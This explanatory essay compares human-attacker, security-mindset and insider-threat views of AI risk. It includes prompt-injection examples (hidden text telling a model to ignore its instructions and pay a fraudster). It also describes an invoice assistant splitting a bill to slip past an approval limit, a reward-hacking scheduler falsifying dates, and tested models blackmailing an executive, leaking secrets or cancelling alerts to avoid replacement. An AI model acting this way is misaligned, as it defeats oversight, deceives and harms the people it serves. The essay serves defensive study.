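Mitre, the organisation where Bell and LaPadula worked, maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK. It groups techniques, such as stealing stored passwords, under tactics, which are attackers' goals, such as moving between computers inside a network. A companion catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems in the same format, and its tactics are also attackers' goals.

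These documents fit the first assumption of the 1970s designs, that an attacker is a person or acts for one. They are also practical tools meant only to catalogue attacks, so they have to leave other things out.

### Instructions hidden in data

Prompt injection fits the human-attacker view well. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, puts it first among attacks on applications built with large language models, the AI models behind chatbots. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 account for the NCSC, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to judge whether CVs meet a job's requirements. One candidate adds hidden text to his CV, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. The model may then do so, although the candidate has only sent in a document and has no access to the recruiter's system.

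Web developers faced a similar problem, SQL injection, in the 1990s. Websites would insert a visitor's text directly into database commands written in the language SQL, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could get the database to run it. Vassilev and colleagues describe prompt injection as a similar flaw, but David C considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix would work. Developers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. A language model has no such separation. It receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV as one stretch of text and uses all of it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word).

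Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, or mark which passages are data. Both make prompt injection harder, but David C thinks there is a good chance that it will never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection has been. Blocking known phrases is even less effective, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a variation on Hardy's compiler. Hardy could fix the compiler by having each user supply a token for the file to be written, but a language model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from a stranger's. David C therefore advises developers to work out what damage an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and to limit that damage with ordinary software. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable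 for the job.

### An assistant that pays invoices

Suppose a building firm has an AI assistant that reads the mail sent to its accounts department and can pay invoices from the firm's bank account. The firm wants to protect its money, the private contents of the mailbox, and its supplier records, which include each supplier's bank account number.

Information enters the assistant from several directions. Anyone in the world can send it an email. Staff give it instructions and edit the supplier records it consults, and the model itself comes from an outside company, which trained it largely on text from the internet. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, stresses that such systems involve many parties with reason to distrust each other, and that misbehaviour by any one of them can make the whole system misbehave. Rescorla is a security engineer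 who wrote the specification for the current version of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. For the building firm, a list of attackers might look like this:

| Attacker | Way in | What the attacker could get |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster with no connection to the firm | An email or attachment | A payment to his own account |
| A dishonest supplier | An invoice or quotation | Too much money, or a contract he doesn't deserve |
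| An employee | The supplier records or the assistant's instructions | Payments to an accomplice |
| The model's provider, or someone who breaks in there | The model itself | The firm's mail, and any payment the assistant can make |
| Someone who plants material on the internet | The model's training data | A hidden behaviour that a chosen phrase sets off |

The firm has trust boundaries where outside mail enters the model's input, where the model's requests reach the payment software, and where the firm sends data to the provider's computers.

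A fraudster crosses the first two with a single email:

1. He sends an invoice for £24,000 that appears to come from the firm's timber supplier. White text on the white page tells the reader that the supplier has changed banks, and to update its records and pay today.
2. The assistant's software combines the firm's instructions, the email and the invoice into one text and sends it to the model.
3. The model can't pay anyone itself. As Rescorla explains, a model uses a tool by producing specially structured text, which the surrounding software recognises and carries out. In this case the model produces a request to change the supplier's account number and then a request to pay.
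4. The software checks that the assistant has permission to do both, finds that it does, and sends the money.

Every access check worked. The fraudster never logged in, and the bank received a valid order from its customer. At Tymshare, too, the system checked the compiler's permission before letting it overwrite the bills.

The firm could reduce the assistant's privileges. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes material from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger may send the firm an invoice, but he may not edit its records or order payments. So while the model reads his email, it should only be able to fill in a form with the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount. An ordinary program, which never receives the email, compares the form with the firm's own orders and pays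 only the account already on file. The white text might still fool the model, but the £24,000 wouldn't go to the fraudster. Bell and LaPadula's "no write down" rule was similar in that what a program had open for reading determined where it could write.

The owner may have bought the assistant to handle the whole task, including suppliers who really have changed banks, but now a member of staff has to phone them. Rescorla regards this trade-off as unavoidable because the powers that make an agent useful also make it dangerous.

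If the firm prefers to let the assistant keep its powers, it could require a manager to approve any payment above £500. This would stop the £24,000 payment, as long as the approval screen shows the account number from the payment order and the manager compares it with a record the assistant can't edit. The number has to come from the order because a summary written by the hijacked assistant might be false. But a fraudster who knows the threshold can ask for 48 payments of £500 instead. If the firm also caps automatic payments at £2,000 a day and checks its bank statement every Friday, he can take at most £10,000 in a five-day week. The firm can then decide whether it could survive that loss, without estimating how easily the model can be fooled.

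Logs also help defenders detect attacks. David C points out that an attacker will probably need several attempts to get the wording right, so a run of failed requests to the payment software may reveal the attack before it succeeds.

None of these measures protects the assistant's judgement. If a supplier hides a line of praise in his quotation, the assistant may recommend him, and the manager who reads the recommendation has no forbidden action to block. Rescorla gives a similar example from academic publishing, where a researcher found hidden prompts in 18 papers. Some of the prompts told AI reviewers to give only positive reviews.

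### When nobody attacks the firm

Now suppose nobody sends the firm anything malicious. A manager tells the assistant to clear all overdue invoices in the firm's ledger by Friday. One is a genuine bill for £1,900, which is above the £500 threshold, and the person who approves payments is on holiday. The assistant pays it in four instalments of £475. The approver would have refused because half the timber had arrived rotten.

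The firm has lost money and the assistant has got round a control, but none of the attackers in the table was involved. NIST's broader list also fits the case poorly. No individual, group, organisation or state sought to exploit the firm. An assessor might record an accident because the manager's instruction was careless, but the manager did not split the payment or know that the assistant would. The structural category is a stretch, because the software wasn't old or short of resources, and paying overdue bills is well within the conditions it was built for. An assessor who used that category anyway would rate how far the effects might spread, but would have nowhere to record that the assistant had changed its method in response to the safeguard. NIST's guide calls such a change "threat shifting", but defines the term only for adversaries.

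The guide presents its categories as examples for organisations to adapt, so an assessor can add one. OWASP has since included "rogue agents" in its list of risks for AI agents. Still, people who start from the standard categories are unlikely to think of this case unprompted.

People who hold the human-attacker view recognize that AI systems can also cause harm without an attacker. Rescorla discusses such cases under safety rather than security. His examples include chatbots that encouraged users to harm themselves or reinforced their delusions, and an agent that tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who worked on AI safety and alignment. He sees the scenario of a superintelligent AI taking over the world after a badly worded instruction as an extreme version of the same malfunction.

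He admits that attacks can be hard to tell from honest use. A user who asks a chatbot for something its designers have ruled out may be attacking it or may not know the rules, and chatbots refuse so many innocent requests that honest users also learn to press on after a refusal. The Ware panel had the same problem in 1970 with programmers who used forbidden instructions by accident.

### Attacks on record

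People who hold this view can point to many victims of crimes committed with AI. Rescorla cites a mother who paid $15,000 after hearing a faked recording of her daughter claiming to be in legal trouble. A Swiss businessman transferred several million francs to someone who had cloned his business partner's voice. Companies can build refusals into the models they host, but users can download many other capable models and remove the refusals with little loss of ability. Rescorla concludes that nobody can keep AI from sophisticated criminals, and that defenders should concentrate on what the criminals do with it.

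The most detailed figures on hacking come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's actions to techniques in ATT&CK and recorded 13,873 observations covering all 14 of the catalogue's tactics.

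Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. For example, 69 percent wanted help developing tools, usually malware. Only 54 (6.5 percent) used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. But the work was becoming more dangerous. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, and the share with a medium score or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. They say better detection may explain part of the increase.

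Guru and colleagues calculated the risk score by adding up scores for the person's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Security teams often multiply threat, vulnerability and impact instead, so a zero for any of them makes the total risk zero. Guru and colleagues wanted to count cases such as a beginner who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a program that can spread from machine to machine. Because the beginner has no hostile intent, multiplying would give a risk of zero even though the program is dangerous.

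The highest score, 100, went to a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that the group had run an espionage campaign against governments and critical infrastructure. The group used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. It stood out because it had connected Claude to hacking tools and built software that let the model carry out successive stages of an attack, deciding on its own what to do next and which data to collect. ATT&CK has entries for the individual techniques but none for an AI model that chooses and combines them without a human. Anthropic is discussing with Mitre how to add this behaviour.

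GTG-1002 is a group of people who built the system and set it to work, so the case still fits the view that attackers are human. However, a catalogue of human methods did not capture what made the case unusual.

More recent evidence comes from Britain, where the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers were using agent software designed for testing defences, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency added that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and that the tools didn't let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do. Martin also reported that the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States,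 had warned in June that AI would transform both attack and defence within months.

This is good evidence that people are doing a great and growing amount of harm with AI, but weaker evidence that most of the harm from AI comes from people misusing it. Anthropic's study sampled only accounts whose owners had misused Claude, so it could not have found harm that occurred without misuse. The NCSC's job is also to look for attackers, and nobody at the building firm would report four payments of £475 to it.

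### The case for leaving motives out

A second argument for the view applies regardless of how often people are to blame. Rescorla lists three reasons an agent might act against its user: the model or its provider may be malicious, the model may make a mistake or follow a badly phrased instruction, or an outsider may hijack it. He advises designers to plan for all three by treating the model as "maximally malicious", so that the damage it can do depends mainly on the powers they give it. If a spending limit works in all three cases, the designer doesn't need to know which one applies. Anderson's term "malicious user" served the same purpose in 1972.

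The example of the invoice assistant only partly supports this. A cap on the total paid against each invoice would have stopped both the fraudster's 48 payments and the assistant's four instalments. But the rule about privileges depends on who wrote the text. It removes the assistant's power to pay when a stranger's email hijacks it, but leaves all its powers in place when the manager, who has full authority, asks it to clear the ledger. Controls on whom an agent listens to therefore work only when the trouble comes from an outsider, unlike controls on what it can do, which work whatever the cause.

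Rescorla's advice also partly supports the view that the AI system itself belongs on the list of threats. A designer who treats the model as maximally malicious has already put it on that list when building defences, though he can still deny that it has any malice.

That denial matters to many security engineers, who think that talk of a model's motives hinders analysis. David C describes a language model as a system that predicts the next token, and it's hard to see how an assessor would score such a system on NIST's scale of intent. At the building firm, someone who asked what the assistant wanted might never notice that the software checked each payment separately, which was the real fault. An engineer could find and fix that fault without any theory of the assistant's mind.

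But assessors score human intent because a person's purpose helps them predict what he will try once they have blocked his first attempt. The assistant had been told to clear the invoices by Friday, which makes its next step fairly predictable. If the firm caps the total for each invoice, the assistant may look for another route, perhaps by asking the supplier to reissue the bill as four smaller ones. An engineer can predict this without believing that the assistant has feelings or resents the rules. If he refuses to describe it as having a goal, he will discover each route only after the assistant has used it.

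The remaining argument for the human-attacker view is that it keeps attention on people who can answer for what they did. Police can arrest a fraudster, and Anthropic can ban an account, but nobody can punish a model in a way that deters the next one. If a firm can say that its AI system went rogue, the people who chose to give it access to the bank account may escape responsibility. David C likewise directs his advice to the developers who build these systems and the managers responsible for the risk.

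This is a good reason to hold people responsible, but it doesn't follow that every harm needs an attacker. In the rotten timber case, the firm might blame the manager who gave the instruction, the company that sold the assistant or the one that trained the model, and none of them attacked anybody. The law already deals with such losses. A carmaker can be liable for faulty brakes even if nobody tampered with the car.

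## The view that aligning AI needs the habits of mind of computer security

Proponents of the security-mindset view think that building an aligned AI requires the habits of mind used in computer security, even if nobody ever attacks the system. They care less about security professionals' lists of attackers than about how those professionals look for flaws.

Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, described the habits of mind of computer security with a story about a toy ant farm. Instead of ants, the box contained a card to fill in with the address where the company should send them. His friend was surprised that ants came by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named. He wrote that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail.

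Several readers replied that good engineers also study failure, and one added that engineers mostly study accidents. Schneier distinguished accidents from attacks in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, writing that a reliable program has to run on "Murphy's computer" and a secure one on "Satan's computer", where an intelligent enemy makes things go wrong in the worst way at the worst time.

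According to the security-mindset view, the designers of a powerful enough AI face "Satan's computer", which fails as if an adversary had chosen its faults, even when nobody is attacking the system. Without an attacker, they would seem to face only "Murphy's computer", which fails by accident.

### Rare failures and strong searches

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the reasoning in MIRI's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). A philanthropist called Amber asks why security is a separate subject, given that programmers already try to prevent crashes. Coral, a security professional, answers with a calculation.

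Suppose a program takes an input of one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. It has 2^8000 possible inputs, or about 10^2400. If 10^100 of them make the program do something its designer never intended, one input in 10^2300 is bad. At a billion random inputs per second, the first bad one will take around 10^2291 seconds to arrive, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. No ordinary test will reveal the fault, but somebody who understands the program may be able to work out a bad input and send it.

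Amber concludes that the programmer is in a battle of wits. Coral corrects her: "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." An optimiser is any process that searches for options that score highly on some measure. It can be a burglar looking for a way in, or software with no ill will towards anyone. If some of the highest-scoring options are the designer's mistakes, a strong search is likely to find them, even if they would rarely come up by chance.

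### Fewer assumptions

Coral calls imagining attacks and blocking each one "ordinary paranoia." She considers this necessary but not enough, and explains why with the example of a password file.

An ordinary paranoid hides the password file in a protected part of the disk, encrypts it, hides the key somewhere else, and perhaps encrypts that key too. Adding more keys may not help, because an attacker who can read the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the whole disk, and the code that hides the extra keys may contain the bug that let him in. Coral would instead store only a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what she types and compares the results. The designer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the file, but she still protects it in case the hash function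 has a flaw.

Coral also suggests that the designer write down why she believes the system is safe, using only factual statements, without phrases such as "too hard" or "strong enough". "Nobody can guess the password" might become two claims: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, making it as unpredictable as 50 coin tosses, and no attacker makes more than a trillion guesses. Since 2^50 is about 1,100 trillion, a trillion guesses would find a random password less than once in a thousand attacks. The second claim depends on further ones, such as that the system rejects guesses less than a second apart on the same connection, the attack lasts under a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections. Those limits allow at most about 800 billion guesses. The designer can then ask whether she believes each of these figures.

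A former security consultant, commenting on *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, described a case in which the assumptions on Coral's list don't hold. A thief who steals the file of hashes can test guesses on his own machines, where nothing slows him down. The consultant thought that any password with less than 45 bits of entropy would then be cracked, and that anyone whose password had less than 80 should feel uncomfortable. Coral's list therefore depends on nobody stealing the file, which is the assumption that hashing was supposed to remove. Even a careful writer left this gap, though writing the list down makes it easier to find.

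A mathematical proof can have the same kind of gap. *AI safety mindset*, an article on Arbital, a website that published many of Yudkowsky's explanations of alignment, describes a builder who proves that his program answers every password with only "Yep" or "Nope", then locks the machine in a fortress. But the program compares passwords one letter at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is right. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover how long the program takes to answer. For a password of 20 lower-case letters, an attacker who uses the timing needs at most 26 guesses per letter, or 520 in all, each repeated often enough to average out network delays. Without the timing, the attacker might need 26^20 guesses, or about 2 × 10^28.

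Coral would also fix faults that look harmless. Her example comes from *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. Companies used to send email from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, expecting any reply to disappear. Then a man registered the domain and began to receive bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. An ordinary paranoid might try to estimate how likely such a registration was, but Coral would arrange things so that she didn't need an estimate.

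The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, similarly treat every crash as a security hole, because it proves that they have misunderstood their own code. Arbital compares them with NASA engineers, who would not accept a space probe that crashed when seven planets lined up, however unlikely that was. NASA has good reason for this habit even without an enemy, because a probe is very expensive and hard to repair after launch.

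### From the attacker to the system's own search

Yudkowsky applies all this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He once suggested measuring how fast such a system was improving, in case it made a breakthrough overnight while nobody was watching. When somebody objected that such fast improvement was unlikely, he replied that designers shouldn't have to guess. He said the system should suspend itself after a fixed amount of improvement until a programmer has checked it, so that the design works whether the improvement takes a year or a millisecond. It should also use a new ability only after an operator has approved it, because an operator may be too slow to forbid the dangerous ones.

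In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (Yudkowsky, 2017), Coral proposes that the same caution applies to any complex system under "strong external or internal optimization pressures". Including internal pressure extends a lesson about outside attackers, such as burglars, to AI. An AI that searches for high-scoring plans puts pressure on a design from inside because it tries possibilities that the designer never considered.

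Arbital's main example is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises a reward signal. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that the agent's creators would control the signal and use it to train the agent to do what they wanted. His student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent could get more reward by taking control of the signal. This would not require a malfunction, because AIXI is defined only to maximise reward.

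The shared difficulty can be put in logical terms, which Arbital offers as a metaphor. An engineer who wants a bridge needs to find one design that stands up:

∃ design *d*: *d* stands.

A security engineer needs a design that survives every attack her opponents can think of:

∃ design *d*, ∀ attacks *a*: *d* withstands *a*.

Bridges also have to withstand every load within their limits, but an engineer can usually list those loads. A designer who gives an AI a score *S* to maximise, and predicts that it will choose plan *p*\*, is in the security engineer's position. She is claiming that *S*(*p*) ≤ *S*(*p*\*) for every plan *p* open to the system, and a single overlooked plan with a higher score makes her wrong.

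| | Computer security | Aligning AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pressure | A person looking for a way in | The system's own search for a high score |
| What the designer may overlook | An input or a route | A plan |
| Worst-case assumption | Someone will find the flaw | The search will find the flaw |
| Attitude to one's own design | Broken until others have tried hard to break it | The same |
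| First line of defence | A barrier that keeps the attacker out | A system that isn't looking for a way past the barrier |

Security has no close counterpart to the last of these, since a bank can't redesign burglars. Developers build their AI, so they may be able to avoid creating an opponent. Arbital recommends relying on this first because it says nobody can build security that would work against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, and that anyone who did build it couldn't be sure they had. Other writers applied the confinement problem, which Lampson had posed about a tax program, to the question of whether people could confine an AI.

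Arbital also proposes the Omni Test, in which developers consider whether their AI would hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, the developers are relying on its weakness. They have written a program that searches for ways to do harm, and they are hoping that it finds none.

### Three loopholes and a fourth

Suppose a clinic receives 100 referrals on one day and can see ten patients a day, starting tomorrow. The manager sets a scheduling program to minimize the average wait, which the program calculates from the referral and appointment dates in the clinic's records. If it fills every slot, ten patients wait one day, ten wait two days, and so on up to ten days. The average wait is then 5.5 days, the lowest possible if the recorded dates are accurate.

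The designer knows that there are dishonest ones, so she blocks the three she can think of:

1. The program could refuse 90 of the referrals and see the other ten patients tomorrow. She requires it to give every referral an appointment.
2. It could book patients through the night, when the clinic is shut. She restricts it to opening hours.
3. It could book ten patients into each of tomorrow's slots. She allows one patient per slot.

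The program then cancels each referral and re-enters it with a date one day before the appointment. Every patient has a separate slot during opening hours, and the records show an average wait of one day, although the patients still wait 5.5 days.

This is reward hacking, like the simulated footballer's trick of kicking the ball out of play. The program compares the available plans and picks the one with the lowest number. When the designer blocks the best plan, the program picks the next best, which may also be a trick. She therefore has to block every trick that produces a figure below 5.5, because her rules fail if she misses even one.

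A weak search can miss the problem. Suppose one plan in a million contains a trick that she hasn't blocked. A program that tries 1,000 plans at random has a 0.1 percent chance of finding one, but a program that tries ten million has a 99.995 percent chance. If she tests her rules on a small version of the program, she will probably see an honest timetable and conclude that three rules are enough.

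Coral would change what the program can do. It could just assign the 100 patients to the 100 slots, and the clinic could keep the referral dates in a file that the program can't alter. The design then depends on two assumptions that an engineer can check: the program can't write to that file, and it can't produce anything except a list of patients and slots. This rules out all four tricks, along with others that nobody has thought of.

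But every remaining timetable has the same average, so the program may choose any of them, including one that puts a patient with a suspected tumour on day ten. Restricting the search stopped the program from falsifying the waiting times. It didn't correct the manager's failure to mention urgency, and a designer can leave something out of a goal as easily as out of a list of rules.

### Where the comparison is weaker

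A commenter on Arbital's page accepted the reasoning behind cases like the clinic's but thought that Yudkowsky was treating two problems as one. In the first, people optimise a system for X, get X, and discover that they didn't want it. In the second, they optimise for X and get a system that pursues Y instead. The commenter found it sensible to assume that a maximiser will maximise very well, but much more speculative to assume that training which achieves anything impressive may produce a malicious superintelligence. The commenter also thought the page had not shown that this resembled a security problem.

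The page's reply was that both problems call for similar thinking. In the first, when a designer blocks one strategy, the system turns to the "nearest unblocked strategy". In the second, a system that pursues Y may pretend to pursue X, so a designer who has removed the differences she noticed still doesn't know which ones remain. The reply describes this kind of mismatch as normal and gives the example of humans, whom evolution selected for passing on their genes but who ended up with no explicit drive to do so.

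The clinic example supports only the first half of this reply. The program there did what its score rewarded, and its designer could have discovered the trick by studying the score. A system that hides its aim would be an adversary in the ordinary sense, and it would be reasonable to treat it as one. But that assumes training produces such systems, which the commenter doubted. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, has likewise objected that the laws governing training are not an opponent that reasons about how to respond.

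The commenter also said that some proposals for controlling AI look bad to a security-minded critic, while others would fail for practical reasons, such as making the system a hundred times as expensive. Researchers who spend their time on the flaws such a critic would notice may never produce anything that people can use. The commenter preferred to find workable methods first and become stricter later, and guessed that this would also have been right in the early days of cryptography.

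In the sequel, Yudkowsky argues instead that nobody can add security to a finished system. Amber has invested in a company building drones that buy and sell goods in poor countries, and its head plans to think about security once he has a prototype. Coral estimates that a secure version would take at least two more years or 50 percent more time, whichever is less. She doubts that an adviser could rescue the project, because if the odds against it are a million to one, good advice might only improve them to 200,000 to one.

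In a comment under *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, someone who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy asked whether lax security was a mistake, since banks lose some money to fraud every year, reimburse their customers and carry on. Coral had allowed for such cases. She thinks it makes sense to fix bugs as they appear if a product can't destroy anything important. So the two sides disagree more about how much damage a failure would do than about how to reason. The stricter approach is justified if the first serious failure of an AI system would be irreparable, but the commenter on Arbital has the better plan if people can catch such failures early and recover from them, as the banks do.

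### What a security professional took from it

Yudkowsky was an outsider to computer security, but a professional who posts as elspood had spent more than twenty years attacking and defending computer systems. *Security Mindset* (elspood, 2022) lists what that work might teach people who want to align AGI.

Much of the advice concerns how organisations behave. elspood found that support from leaders and the incentives they set predicted the rate of security defects better than anything else. One employer threatened to dismiss any developer who marked a defect as closed without fixing it. elspood also asked teams to write three "abuser stories" for each new feature, such as a customer ordering 2^64 + 1 items, or paying minus $100 and asking for a refund. Few engineers picked up the security mindset, but one or two "champions" in a team made a large difference.

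These practices help even when there is no attacker. A customer can type a minus sign by accident, and a manager who rewards people for fixing defects will have fewer accidents as well as fewer break-ins. The same is true of elspood's preferred technical remedy, making a whole class of mistakes impossible. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, disappeared from web applications once programmers could no longer manage memory directly.

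The lesson about blacklists depends on an adversary, or something that acts like one. Every year elspood tested the same organisation and reported the same flaw, cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker put code into a web page that other people see. Every year the organisation wrote a more complicated filter to catch the previous year's examples, and elspood got past it with a new one. The real solution was to encode whatever users typed so that browsers would display it and never run it. The filters might have been good enough against customers who typed odd characters by mistake, but they failed because elspood came back each year looking for a gap. The lesson applies to an AI only if it searches for gaps as persistently as elspood did.

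elspood still recommended making the lists, because programmers had needed many examples of cross-site scripting before they understood the general solution. A reader objected that a few people had known the right fix from the start, which isn't true of alignment. elspood agreed that some had worked it out early, but said that the knowledge had spread slowly even among specialists, and expected the average machine-learning engineer to do unsafe things for a very long time.

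In another reply, a reader corrected elspood's claim that the halting problem makes full formal assurance impossible. The halting problem is that no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever finish. The reader pointed out that a checker doesn't have to judge every program, because it can approve those it can prove secure and send the rest back for rewriting. elspood accepted this and thought that designers could probably build systems whose alignment a program could check, if somebody could define the relevant qualities formally. People can often write such a definition for a password program or a web server, but writing one for alignment is a large part of the problem.

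elspood also proposed bounties for flaws in alignment plans and for information about reckless AI projects. One reader found a loophole: a man could build a dangerous AI where the law allowed it, and a friend could report him and split the money. Another had offered $1,000 to anyone who could change his mind, and nobody had tried. He suspected that people gain status by proposing solutions and lose it by knocking down other people's.

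elspood answered that security has communities that admire people who break things, and that if a bounty kept rising and nobody claimed it, this would be quite a strong sign that a plan might work. But elspood also warned, as Anderson had about tiger teams, against mistaking breakers who had run out of ideas for a victory by the builders. An unclaimed bounty is evidence about what people can find for the money, and a system that searches better than they do could still find more.

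The post drew many parallels between computer security and alignment, but elspood considered alignment "an oblique or orthogonal problem in many ways" and could imagine people solving it before software security.

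## The view that the AI system itself may be the insider threat

Yudkowsky and elspood took habits of mind from computer security. Those who hold the insider view also take one of its categories, the insider threat, which is harm done by someone who already has legitimate access. They put the AI system itself in that category, which makes it a threat actor, like a dishonest clerk or a recruited spy.

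### Insiders before AI

James Anderson's 1972 report focused on a malicious user with an account. A customer later asked his firm, James P. Anderson Co., how to make better use of audit trails, the records a computer keeps of who did what. The firm's *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) sorts attackers by whether they are allowed to use the computer and whether they are allowed to use the data or program they are after. Someone who isn't allowed to use the computer commits "external penetration", even if they are an employee in the same building. Someone who is allowed to use the computer but not the data or program commits "internal penetration". Someone who is allowed to use both and abuses that permission commits "misfeasance".

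Anderson then asked which inside users an audit trail could help detect. A masquerader, who logs in with a colleague's password, adds his activity to the colleague's, so odd hours or an unusual volume of data may reveal him. A legitimate user who abuses his access leaves records that look ordinary. Anderson doubted that any statistical method would detect him printing Snoopy calendars or taking two extra records, though taking a large amount of data should stand out. The hardest to detect is the clandestine user, who has seized control of the machine and can stop it from recording his activity. Anderson called him "the little man who isn't there", and suggested keeping separate audit trails for each major component and continually comparing the operating system with a reference copy.

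By this scheme, the building firm's assistant that split a £1,900 bill into four payments committed misfeasance, since it had permission to use both the payment software and the account. But Anderson defined a threat as a possible "deliberate" attempt, and used "risk" for accidental exposure through faulty hardware or software. It isn't obvious whether the assistant was a threat or a risk in these senses.

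Employers have since built programmes to deal with insider threats. The Software Engineering Institute's *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats*, first published in 2005, advises them to log and audit what employees do online and to cut off access when somebody leaves. The more recent *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* also covers least privilege (giving people only the access their jobs need) and separation of duties (ensuring that nobody can complete a sensitive transaction alone). It recommends a baseline of normal behaviour to compare people against, and positive incentives that give staff a reason to be loyal.

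*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) proposed applying experience with human insiders to AI. Paul Martin had headed the British agency that advises on protecting national infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer works on AI at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who breaks an employer's trust in a way that could do harm, and they argue that the definition covers AI if "entity" replaces "person". They divide an insider programme into what an employer does before trusting someone, such as checking for a criminal record or large debts, and what it does afterwards, such as monitoring. Employers need both, because most known insiders turned against their organisations only after joining. Deterrence works alongside these measures by making would-be insiders expect to get caught.

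### Blackmail at a simulated company

Two months later, in June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, the study that made the comparison famous. In its subtitle, Anthropic called language models possible insider threats. According to the legal scholar Peter Salib in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025), the researchers told each of 16 models that a company had bought it to work as an email agent. They gave it a harmless goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, along with the company's email archive and tools for sending messages. The company and everyone in it were fictional.

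In the best-known scenario, the model finds emails showing that an executive called Kyle plans to wipe it at five o'clock and install a replacement. In some versions, other emails show colleagues failing to talk him out of it. The model also finds an email revealing that Kyle is having an affair. One Claude model wrote to him: "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

| Model | Version of the test | Share of runs with blackmail |
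|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Main | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Main | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | Main | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | Main | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Main | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Adjusted | 12% |
| o3 | Adjusted | 9% |
| o4-mini | Adjusted | 1% |

The main figures come from *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025). The others come from the news site iAfrica, which also explained that the researchers left OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini out of the main results because those models had misread the original prompts.

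The researchers varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the model's goal and whether the model faced replacement. Some models had no stated goal and learned only that a better system with the same aims would replace them, and they still blackmailed Kyle at high rates. In a second scenario, nobody threatened the model, but the company had turned away from the goal it had given the model, and an apparent competitor asked for confidential plans. The researchers made clear that there was no penalty for refusing and no reward for leaking. All 16 models leaked the plans, at rates from 4 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99 or 100 percent for GPT-4.1 and several others.

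In a third scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model was in charge of passing on emergency alerts. On average, the models cancelled the alert in about 60 percent of runs. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94 percent, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

In the control runs, which removed the pressure on the model, no model blackmailed anybody, and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked anything, in one run out of a hundred. This comparison is the strongest part of the study because it ties the harmful acts to the conflict rather than to general carelessness. It also doesn't depend on the models' written accounts of their reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached a decision. Salib calls the behaviour purposeful "in the behaviorist sense" and takes no position on whether the models have real intentions.

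### Objections, answers and later tests

Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and Nolan quotes them describing the server-room scenario as "extremely contrived". The emails about Kyle's stubbornness were included to rule out honest persuasion, which Salib thinks many models would otherwise have tried first. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, wrote that he had gone through hundreds of prompts to get Claude to blackmail anyone, according to a post quoted in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*. The 96 percent rate therefore measures how well the prompt worked on that model, not how often an AI office assistant would blackmail its manager.

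Other critics thought the story was too strange to represent any real situation. Language models learn to continue text plausibly, and blackmail is a likely ending for a story with a secret affair, a deadline and a threatened machine. The researchers replied that they had set out to prove only that such situations exist. Anthropic had trained its models to avoid this conduct even in far-fetched settings, so the training had failed, whether or not the model was playing a role. One critic rewrote the story as a routine change of supplier and found that blackmail became rare. The model still often tried other ways of staying in use, but the results changed sharply once the critic removed an instruction telling the model to consider what the situation meant for its goals.

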